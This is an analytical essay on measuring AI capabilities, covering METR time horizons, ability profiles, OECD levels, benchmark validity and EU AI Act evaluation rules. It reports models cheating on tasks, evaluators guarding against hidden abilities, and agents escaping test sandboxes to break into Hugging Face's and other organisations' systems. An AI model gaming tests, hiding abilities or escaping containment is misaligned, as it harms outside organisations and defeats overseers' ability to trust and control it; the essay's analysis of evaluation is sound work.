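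Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot fully describe a model. They chose the simplest formula to see whether it would be informative, and it predicted scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. This is a reasonable defence of using the index to summarise general progress, but a buyer choosing between a Claude and a Gemini model for a coding job needs the information in the other 19%.

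The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence on the result, even though no model's answers have changed. Ho and colleagues suggest that practitioners refit the scale to the benchmarks they find most reliable or relevant. This might help the small firm, but it and the regulator would then be using different scales. The scale leaves out price and speed, so the developer who picked Z for its low cost would still need a separate measure.

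### Human time as the unit

A capability of 2.65 is hard to picture. METR expresses capability in hours instead, using a method that Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its researchers assemble tasks, mostly in software, and establish how long each takes a skilled person. They run the model on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

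Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as Epoch's, but task difficulty is based on how long people take rather than on other models' scores.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the fitted success rate is 80%. Models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. For example, two hypothetical models, V and W, could both have a 50% horizon of four hours. If each halving of task length doubles V's odds of success and quadruples W's, V's 80% horizon is one hour and W's is two hours.

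| Time for a skilled person | V succeeds | W succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 67% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 6% |

V's 80% horizon is one hour and W's is two, so a firm that needs reliable work would prefer W, but a misuser who can retry a 16-hour task until it works would do much better with V. At a 99% success rate, the horizons would shrink to about two and a half minutes for V and 24 minutes for W, if the curve still held at that level. Publishing *h* and *β* together would serve all of these readers, whereas the 50% horizon alone doesn't show the difference.

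A time horizon of four hours describes a model's performance on METR's tasks, under METR's conditions. It doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or could replace half a day of somebody's job. Still, readers outside the field can understand hours, and Ho and colleagues used them to interpret their own capability scale. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models in METR's data. On the rest, the line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The line gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes and GPT-5 about three hours, while METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes and 214 minutes. The two methods use different inputs, so their rough agreement is some evidence that both track something general.

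It is less clear whether longer tasks are harder in the relevant sense. Ten simple additions take about ten times as long as one, and a model is more likely to make a mistake, but they need no more skill in arithmetic. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this *amalgamation* and warn that it leads evaluators to underestimate abilities. A defender of time horizons could answer that real jobs are long too, and that accumulated mistakes matter to an employer whatever their cause. An engineer who wants to fix the model would still need to know whether it fails at long tasks because of their length or because they contain something it cannot do.

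### A profile of abilities

Zhou and colleagues separate those causes by rating every task on 18 scales. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The last two are volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the same task is to appear already in textbooks or on the internet. Each scale runs from 0, where the task makes no such demand, to 5 and above, with a written description and three examples for every level. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply these rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

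To measure an ability, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand exceeds the demand for that ability, group them by level and fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. They point out that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

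To predict whether a model will succeed at a new task, someone rates the task with the same rubrics and checks whether any of the model's abilities fall short of the task's demands. Zhou and colleagues give a small example with four scales. A model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. The comparison also explains the likely failure and suggests a remedy, such as simplifying that part of the task.

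To estimate the actual probability of success, they train a separate predictor for each model on the 18 ratings and an estimate of how easily someone could guess the answer. Across 15 language models, these predictors did better than ones based on the question's text, and the advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from the training data. This is the strongest evidence for the common-scale view, because a developer with unlisted uses lacks a test that predicts success on unfamiliar tasks. The small firm, for instance, could rate its own repairs and compare the ratings with Y's profile without running Y.

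It would be a bit early for the firm to rely on this. The first version covers text questions, not agents that work through hundreds of steps, so nobody knows how well it would predict an overnight repair. Its predictions also depend on the ratings. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those people were also following the rubrics, so the agreement shows that the rubrics are clear, not that they divide abilities in the right places.

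One advantage of these values over Epoch's is that a competitor's new release cannot change them, because Zhou and colleagues calculate a model's abilities from that model's results alone. Other researchers can also use the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the dimensions to pick small subsets of benchmark questions, which makes testing cheaper.

### Levels that policy makers can read

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote its scales for people who may never look at a benchmark. Each of the nine scales is named after a human ability. Three concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (with learning and memory) and metacognition (with critical thinking).

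Every indicator has five levels. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, level 1 covers challenges that AI has already solved, such as the retrieval that Google Search performs, and level 5 means reproducing all aspects of the human ability. Levels 2, 3 and 4 mark qualitative steps between them. Standard benchmarks exist mainly for the middle of the scale. There are few or no tests towards the top, where experts estimate the level from whatever evidence they can find.

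AI receives the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The rating describes the state of the art as a whole, so it can't help anyone choose between individual systems. The levels are also only ranked, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, so averaging the nine ratings would make little sense.

The OECD's ratings, completed in November 2024, put AI systems between level 2 and level 3. If the frontier has kept to the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, 0.55 units a year, it has since advanced by about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The OECD based its levels on human abilities because these change slowly, so the descriptions of the levels may still hold, but the ratings are out of date. The organisation planned a first update for early 2026, along with a regular survey of experts.

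Policy makers need a stable vocabulary more than they need the latest top score, and the indicators suit that purpose. OECD (2026) compares the nine ratings with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect over the next five to ten years. It found that routine information processing and administrative work were closest to what AI can do, while work that depends on judgement in context, understanding people and taking responsibility was furthest away. A time horizon could not have produced that comparison because it doesn't measure the ability to deal with people separately.

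### Whether the tests tell abilities apart

A profile is useful only if its parts measure different things. Social scientists check this in two ways. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same construct agree closely, and *discriminant validity* means that measures of different constructs agree less closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH results matched results on history trivia just as closely, nobody could claim that MATH measures mathematical skill in particular.

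Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran both checks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They gathered results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 are meant to measure capabilities and 39 aspects of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then dropped four that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting distorted the results. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models.

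Benchmarks for the same capability, such as two reasoning benchmarks, usually put the models in a similar order. But a reasoning benchmark often agreed just as well with a knowledge benchmark, so the benchmarks didn't distinguish one capability from another, except for summarisation.

Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether two separate abilities predicted held-out answers better than one shared ability. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using two abilities raised this chance by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs with one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, so separating reasoning from knowledge helped slightly less than separating two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for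 pairs that set refusing harmful requests against refusing harmless ones, which shows that the method can detect a real difference.

Convergence was weaker among safety benchmarks. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often ranked models differently from other benchmarks with the same label. BBQ, which developers often report as their only test of bias, ranked models more like a reasoning benchmark than like other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't show which.

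The format of a test also influenced the rankings. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge formed their own group, largely regardless of subject.

These results cast doubt on reading "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores as separate facts about a model. They are more favorable to Epoch's index, since tests that all rank models in much the same order lose little when combined into one number. Zhou and colleagues partly address the problem by rating questions one at a time, so their ratings would identify a "reasoning" benchmark full of factual questions as a knowledge test. Desai and colleagues tested benchmark labels, not Zhou and colleagues' demand scales. But two pairs of those scales also had correlations above 0.8, so the same doubt applies to them, though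 less strongly.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the concepts. The models whose sizes are public ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). In a group this mixed, large models may beat small ones at everything, which would hide finer differences. Similarly, if a teacher tested six-year-olds and adults together, those who did better at spelling would also tend to do better at arithmetic.

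Kearns tried to remove that effect in a thesis posted in February 2026, which uses results for 4,395 models on 19 groups of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part that model size could explain. A standard statistical search for underlying abilities produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles had in common, and a second that accounted for 16%. Kearns suspected that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size, and built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. This model produced two large factors instead of one, accounting for 41% and 36%. A third, at 14%, covered much the same puzzles as the second factor in the standard search.

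The S-shaped curve, more than the size term, seems to explain this apparent support for profiles. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without the size term, and the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. An analyst who assumes straight lines will therefore find one dominant ability in the same answers that show two of similar weight when curves are assumed. This illustrates Jo and Wilson's warning about unstated theories.

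One way to choose between such theories is to test their predictions. Kearns hid one group of puzzles at a time and tried to predict the best AI models' results on it from their estimated abilities. The average error was 1.156 with the new model, 1.473 with an earlier method that ignores measurement error, and 3.561 with size alone. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant, and the new model was more accurate on only 12 of the 19 groups. Estimated abilities clearly predict results on unfamiliar tasks better than size does, but nobody has yet shown which set of abilities is right.

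### When a model cheats

A time horizon should be less open to these disputes because hours have a meaning outside any statistical model, but it can still be disputed. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave three values for the model's 50% horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The value depends on how METR counted cheating, which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended.

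An evaluator can score such a run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a pass. The measured horizon will normally be lowest with the first option and highest with the last. The effect is large at the top of the range because there are few very long tasks. Once a model passes most of them, the 50% point lies beyond the longest task and the evaluator has to extend the curve without data. METR had already said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only the lowest of the three values is below 16 hours, and METR described its June figures as not robust.

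The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings. Ho and colleagues estimate that horizons double every four or five months, so the rule for counting cheating makes as much difference as a year and a half or more of progress across the industry.

The right rule again depends on the purpose of the measurement, even though every audience measures in hours. The small firm would count cheating as failure, because a program is still broken if it passes its tests only through the agent's tampering. An engineer who wants to know what the model can do without cheating might leave those runs out. A regulator worried about models that evade oversight would want the number of cheated runs, which none of the three horizons shows.

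Defenders of a common scale can reply that the shared unit exposed the problem. Because all three values are in hours, any reader can see that the treatment of cheating changes the result by a factor of 24. If each audience had received its own measure in different units, readers might have mistaken the disagreement for a difference between tests. This is a good argument for publishing the values side by side with the rule for each, but a weaker one for publishing a single headline horizon.

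Even with a scale that had none of these faults, a regulator would still have to decide where to set a limit. They can't tell from a horizon of 11.3 hours whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, or whether 5 hours would already be too many. For that, they need an account of how a capability leads to a particular harm.

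## The view that risk and burden should decide what regulators require

Unlike the other audiences, a regulator can make somebody else run a test. The small firm in the repair example wastes its own money if it tries Y and learns nothing, but a regulator that orders a useless test wastes the developer's money and may delay a harmless product. On this view, a regulator should therefore begin with a *risk scenario*, a description of how a model's capability could lead to a specific harm, and then require the least burdensome evaluation that reveals enough about that scenario.

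Suppose the regulator worries that someone will use a model to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and attack a hospital through it. For the attack to succeed, the person has to get access to the model, the model has to find the flaw and help turn it into a working attack, and the hospital's defences have to fail. The number of repairs the model solved at least once is some evidence of whether it could find the flaw, provided that skill at repair resembles skill at attack. The regulator needs other evidence about access and defences, which this number doesn't measure.

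### What the European Union asks of evaluations

The European Union's rules reflect much of this view. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives providers one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text of the Code's part on evaluations.

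A company that signs the Code first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose. These always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company writes scenarios for each risk and then evaluates the model. Measure 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art methods that suit both the model and the risk, with examples ranging from question sets to studies of how much a model helps people. It doesn't specify a benchmark or a pass mark.

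To meet the quality standards in Appendix 3, evaluations need *internal validity*, meaning the result is accurate within the test, and *external validity*, meaning it is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Other people must also be able to reproduce the evaluations. Elicitation must at least match what the misusers in the scenario could manage and the tools that ordinary customers are likely to connect to the model.

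The rule on elicitation can change a measure a great deal. Elsewhere the chapter describes a group of attackers who might steal a model, comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A regulator could use the same description for people who might misuse a model. At X's $4 an attempt, that budget would buy more than 200,000 attempts. A regulator that stopped testing after five attempts would learn rather little about what this group could obtain.

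Under Appendix 3, evaluators must also reduce the chance that a model hides its abilities, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the case for release depends on safeguards, evaluators must attack those too. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searches early and finds none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

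That last exemption is one of several places where the Code reduces the burden. To use it, a company must foresee no materially different scenario and know of no difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks. The Code also allows lighter checks between full assessments and includes a general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. It does not explain how to tell when a particular test is too burdensome.

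### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

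The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

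According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters that all the companies had answered the safety questions by 9 November. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which the companies' agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

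The Commission had asked both companies about their conduct and, by its own account, had gone no further. Starting with questions suits the view, since answering a question burdens a company less than undergoing an evaluation. But the answers are the company's own description of its tests. An open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* objects that the Act's most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations, and urges the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

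The Commission seems to be preparing to examine advanced models itself. It is building secure environments for testing them, according to a Heise report relayed in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations, which give outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. Such access could reveal far more than a questionnaire, but it would also be much more intrusive. The AI Office would need a way to decide when the extra information justifies the intrusion.

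### Suitable, necessary and balanced

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) base their proposal in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* on the principle of proportionality, which binds EU regulators and requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

A suitable evaluation is effective enough to help assess the risk. Mougan and colleagues equate effectiveness with *informational value*, the information an evaluation provides about the risk, and give four criteria for judging it. The last column applies them to the invented repair benchmark and the hospital scenario.

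| Criterion | What it requires | The 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information | Partly: the agent works on code, but no defender responds |
| Sensitive | The test can detect meaningful changes in performance | Limited: X already solves 90 at least once |
| Specific | The tasks relate closely to the risk | Weak: repairing a flaw differs from exploiting it |
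| Rigorous | The test follows measurement science, including validity and reliability | Uncertain: repeated attempts help, but some tasks may be faulty |

All four are matters of degree. Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum to be judged case by case, with advice from scientists. The repair benchmark might be good enough for a first look at the hospital scenario, but it would be a poor basis for restricting a model.

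An evaluation is necessary if no alternative is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the evaluation. It also includes intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or disruption to a service.

By this standard the regulator shouldn't require the full run of 500 attempts on X. It only wants to know which repairs X can solve at least once, so the evaluator could move on to the next repair after the first success. The 40 repairs that X solves every time would take one attempt each, and the 10 it never solves would take five. The other 50 would take between one and five each, for a total of between 140 and 340 attempts. At $4 per attempt, the cost would fall from $2,000 to between $560 and $1,360, and the regulator would get the same answer.

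But the firm would lose its evidence, because nobody could count the repairs solved five times out of five if the evaluator stopped after one success. A test can be the least burdensome for the regulator because it omits what another audience needs.

Balance concerns whether a single evaluation's burden clearly outweighs its information. Suppose X completes a certain repair on one attempt in five, on average, and that attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts reveal this ability is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table shows that chance next to the most the regulator's test could cost over all 100 repairs.

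| Attempts allowed per repair | Maximum cost | Chance of revealing the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 20% |
| 5 | $2,000 | 67% |
| 10 | $4,000 | 89% |
| 20 | $8,000 | 99% |

The first extra $1,600 adds 47 percentage points, while the last $4,000 adds about 10. Those last 10 points may be worth the money if a missed ability could shut down a hospital, but not if it could only deface a website. Mougan and colleagues say the regulator should consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and how confident it is in both estimates. It should also weigh the burden relative to the provider's size, since the same test is harder on a start-up than on a large company.

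They combine the three steps in a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each method is a curve, and each point on the curve is a version of the method with, for example, a particular sample size or set of tools. An evaluation *x* has burden *b*(*x*) and effectiveness *e*(*x*). It is suitable if *e*(*x*) reaches the required minimum, and necessary if no evaluation *y* has both *e*(*y*) ≥ *e*(*x*) and *b*(*y*) < *b*(*x*). The necessary evaluations form the *Pareto frontier*, along which greater effectiveness always means a greater burden, and balancing means choosing a point on this frontier.

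### Three cyber evaluations compared

Mougan and colleagues try the method on a scenario much like the hospital one, in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing ways of testing for this.

HonestCyberEval is the easiest for the model and the cheapest to run. Its flaws are artificial, and it shows the model the relevant parts of the code. BountyBench is closer to real security work and has a wider range of tasks, so fewer models will score near zero or the maximum. It also requires several connected systems. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws, and it tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation. Its larger number of cases makes its results more statistically reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

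Each method has versions that provide a level of information the other two can't provide with less burden, so all three are on the frontier. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if signs of higher risk emerge.

The order makes sense because an easy test is more informative when the model fails it. A model that cannot exploit a flaw it has been led to is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, whereas one that passes may still need the guidance.

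A hypothetical example shows that failing the easy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model could carry out the scenario. A capable model passes the easy test 99% of the time, and an incapable one passes half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is capable drops from 20% to 0.5%, but if it passes, the chance rises only to 33%.

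A model's failure on the screen is reassuring only if elicitation was good. Dubois and colleagues read their logs and found that agents sometimes refuse steps that look dangerous. If refusals or poor prompts made a capable model fail 20% of the time instead of 1%, a failure would leave a 9% chance that the model was capable. The requirement in Appendix 3 to bring out a model's full ability therefore matters even for the cheapest screen, and someone should read the failed runs before the more expensive tests are dropped.

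The case study provides little evidence for the method. Mougan and colleagues call it simplified and rank the three methods in words, without measuring how much information or burden each one involves. A regulator could use the case study to rank the tests, but not to decide how many runs of CyberGym a company must do.

### From a threshold to a measure

An evaluation result leads to a decision only if someone has said what result would be too high. The Code mostly leaves this to developers. Under Measure 4.1, a company sets measurable tiers, defined by capabilities, for each of the four listed risks, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It must also allow a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must deal with it before proceeding.

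A threshold links a scenario to a measure. In the hospital case, a company might say that a model crosses the threshold if it lets a person without security training attack well-defended systems. This specifies a user, a task and a target, so evaluators know to test with novices, or a simulation of their behaviour, and with systems that have realistic defences. A score of 90 on the repair benchmark couldn't by itself show whether the model crosses the threshold, however precisely they measured it.

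In June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which reports the two models' tests and risks. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

Both statements can be true, because a model may save a capable team a lot of work without enabling it to build a novel weapon. But a reader who saw only the CB-2 verdict might miss the help that Anthropic found, and one who saw only the remark about uplift might think the model had crossed the threshold. The developer's wording of the threshold determines which finding counts. The developer also picks and interprets the tests, so an outside evaluator can contribute most by asking in advance which results would lead to the opposite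 verdict.

### A model's score and human uplift

*Human uplift* is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. Field studies of productivity measure a similar difference in ordinary work. The comparison matters in a risk scenario because someone intent on misuse still has search engines, textbooks and colleagues without the model. A model might answer every question in a biology exam and add nothing for someone who could have looked up the answers. Correct answers might also fail to help because the person can't carry out the instructions in practice.

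In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of this kind in biology. They gave laboratory work to 153 novices, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some with the internet only. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, so the measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points.

Four of the 77 people with the models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them, so one more success in the first group would have almost erased the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points worse with the models to about 6 points better. The trial therefore gives good grounds to doubt that these models turned many novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled a small chance of success. The trial would have needed about 630 people, four times as many as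 it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

The trial gives regulators information that they could not get from an exam score. It was realistic and specific in Mougan and colleagues' sense, because people were observed doing the work. It was also burdensome, since recruiting and supervising 153 people in a laboratory takes far longer than running a benchmark overnight. Developers had released much stronger models by the time the results came out, so the trial is not evidence that a model from late 2026 is safe.

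The study by Hong and colleagues also doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5. It tested novices with older models, while Anthropic was writing about well-resourced actors and a newer model. An expert team may gain from advice that a beginner can't use. A regulator worried about misuse by both groups would need separate evidence for each.

### Harms that nobody listed

If every required test starts from a scenario, harms that nobody thought of may go unmeasured. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as "immature" and finds that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

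Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities can itself create danger, as incidents in summer 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. As Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

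Defenders of the scenario approach can point out that the Code already lists loss of control among its four risks. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking a prediction. Companies must report serious incidents and monitor models after release, and what they learn should lead to new scenarios. This answer is reasonable in principle, but it depends on somebody noticing problems, and Virkkunen said that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press and that companies seemed not always to know what their agents were doing.

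Open-ended testing is also hard to justify under the proportionality method, which counts an evaluation as specific when it is tied to a risk. A search for unknown problems isn't tied to any particular risk, so a regulator that applied the criteria strictly would probably drop it first. It would do better to treat discovery as a separate purpose, give it a fixed share of the testing budget, and judge it by the problems it finds over several years. The precautionary principle offers some legal support for this. Mougan and colleagues note that, like proportionality, it binds EU administration, and they give considerable weight to continuing evaluations until confidence in the risk estimate is adequate.

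The incidents also suggest broadening the definition of burden. Mougan and colleagues count costs to the provider and disruption to its users. Hugging Face neither provided nor used the tested models in that evaluation, yet it bore some of the burden. A more realistic cyber evaluation can do more damage if containment fails, so the regulator should include the risk to outsiders when it compares tests.

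### Information without an agreed unit

The method asks regulators to compare information with burden, but nobody has a unit for information, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. They call for a set of metrics, because one evaluation may be more informative about some aspects of a risk and less reliable about others, followed by a value judgement where the evidence is insufficient. A ranked scale like the OECD's wouldn't solve this, because it could rank two evaluations without showing how much extra burden the better one justifies.

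This weakens the test of necessity in particular. Suppose one evaluation is more realistic and another is more rigorous. Neither is at least as effective as the other in every respect, so neither can make the other unnecessary, even if one costs ten times as much. The more aspects a regulator considers, the more evaluations pass the test. In the cyber case study, all three methods passed.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) defend judgement in a related setting, a draft of the EU's AI Act and its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that affect fundamental rights. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, they argue that how much risk is acceptable depends on values and context, and that a standard of reasonableness that admits this is more workable than a demand to reduce risk "as far as possible". They want regulators to give detailed guidance and the people affected to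 have a real say. EU courts also leave regulators some discretion over complex technical assessments. By this reasoning, a judgement without a unit can still be legitimate if the regulator states its assumptions openly.

That addresses the complaint about legitimacy better than the one about measurement, because two careful regulators could still require different tests of the same model, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

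A partial remedy is to ask whether any possible result would change the decision. Suppose the regulator will require an extra safeguard if the chance that a model is capable exceeds 5%. With good elicitation, failing the easy test lowers that chance from 20% to 0.5%, so the result could spare the developer the safeguard. With poor elicitation, failing lowers it only to 9%, so the regulator requires the safeguard whether the model passes or fails, and the test has no value for this decision. The regulator can work this out without estimating the value of information, but it still needs rough probabilities and a limit it is willing to defend.

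None of this helps the small firm much in deciding whether Y is worth using, because the limit concerns harm to other people. A model can stay well below that limit and still break the firm's software every other night. For that decision, the firm needs evidence from work like its own.

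## The view that users need results from real use

A firm that has a model do its repairs overnight pays for the failures itself, so it needs to know how often the model will fail and what each repair costs, including checking. People who hold this view want users to start from such results when choosing measures, using records from their own setting or one much like it. A public test score can help a user decide which models to try, but it shows little about how those models will perform in the user's own work.

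### Rankings and what users gain from them

The argument is older than today's chatbots. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applied it to leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by their scores on a shared test. The paper treated both the leaderboard and the people who use the models as buyers, and compared their utility, the economic term for the benefit a buyer gets from a product.

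On a leaderboard, a gain in accuracy counts only if it lifts a model past a rival, whereas a user may benefit from any gain. In one example, a simple statistical method answers 78% of questions correctly, a small neural network 81% and a large model 92%. Someone with a modest computer might be happiest with a light model that gets 85%, but it wouldn't top the ranking, so developers have less reason to build it.

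Most leaderboards at the time also left out the cost of running a model, so a model could rank first and be useless to somebody who couldn't afford it. Handling unfamiliar questions well didn't raise a model's rank either, unless the test included such questions.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought no single ranking could satisfy everyone, because users want different things. They wanted leaderboards to require figures on size, speed and energy use, and to let readers set their own weights. A researcher could estimate a group's weights by asking its members, for example, how much they would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds. On such a leaderboard, the firm in the repair example could put all its weight on repairs solved every time, but it couldn't put any on hours of human help, because the evaluator never recorded them.

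Four years later, people who worked with models still relied on partial information. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score could stop a project, but product and policy staff seldom thought a good one was enough to justify a launch. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person over time but a poor way to compare two people's health. At one company, no benchmark resembled the customers' data, so staff judged the model's output by hand.

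Nineteen interviews can't show how common these habits are, and Hardy and colleagues recruited some participants through others. The interviews also date from September 2024, before agents did much everyday office work. But the interviews do explain why a user might reject one model based on a benchmark but want other evidence before relying on another.

### What preference votes measure

One way to bring users in is to ask them which answer they like. On voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads replies from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better one. The site then gives each model a rating, chosen so that the gap between two ratings predicts how the votes will split. On the scale that chess players use, the formula is

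share of votes for A over B = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes between them.

This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch fits to benchmark scores, and a single rating has the same weakness here. It can't show that X is better for one kind of request and Y for another. Suppose a fifth of the voters are programmers, and 80% of them prefer Y's answers to X's, while only 40% of the other voters do. Y then gets 48% of all votes and ranks below X. A software firm that followed the overall rating would choose X, even though four in five programmers preferred Y. A separate rating for programming requests would avoid that mistake.

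Preference votes capture qualities that pass-or-fail tests miss, such as an explanation's clarity or tone. But a visitor judges one reply soon after reading it, and usually pays nothing for it. They may not find out whether the code still works a week later, or whether the model would have answered as well on a second try. A vote therefore measures how much an answer appeals to the site's visitors, which is only part of how useful the model would be at work.

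Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest inferring what people value from the models they actually use, a method economists call revealed preference. These choices reflect price and experience as well as first impressions. But companies rarely publish usage figures, and people often choose without knowing much about the alternatives. A firm may also keep using a model because it has signed a contract or because switching would be a nuisance.

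### Dependability in separate parts

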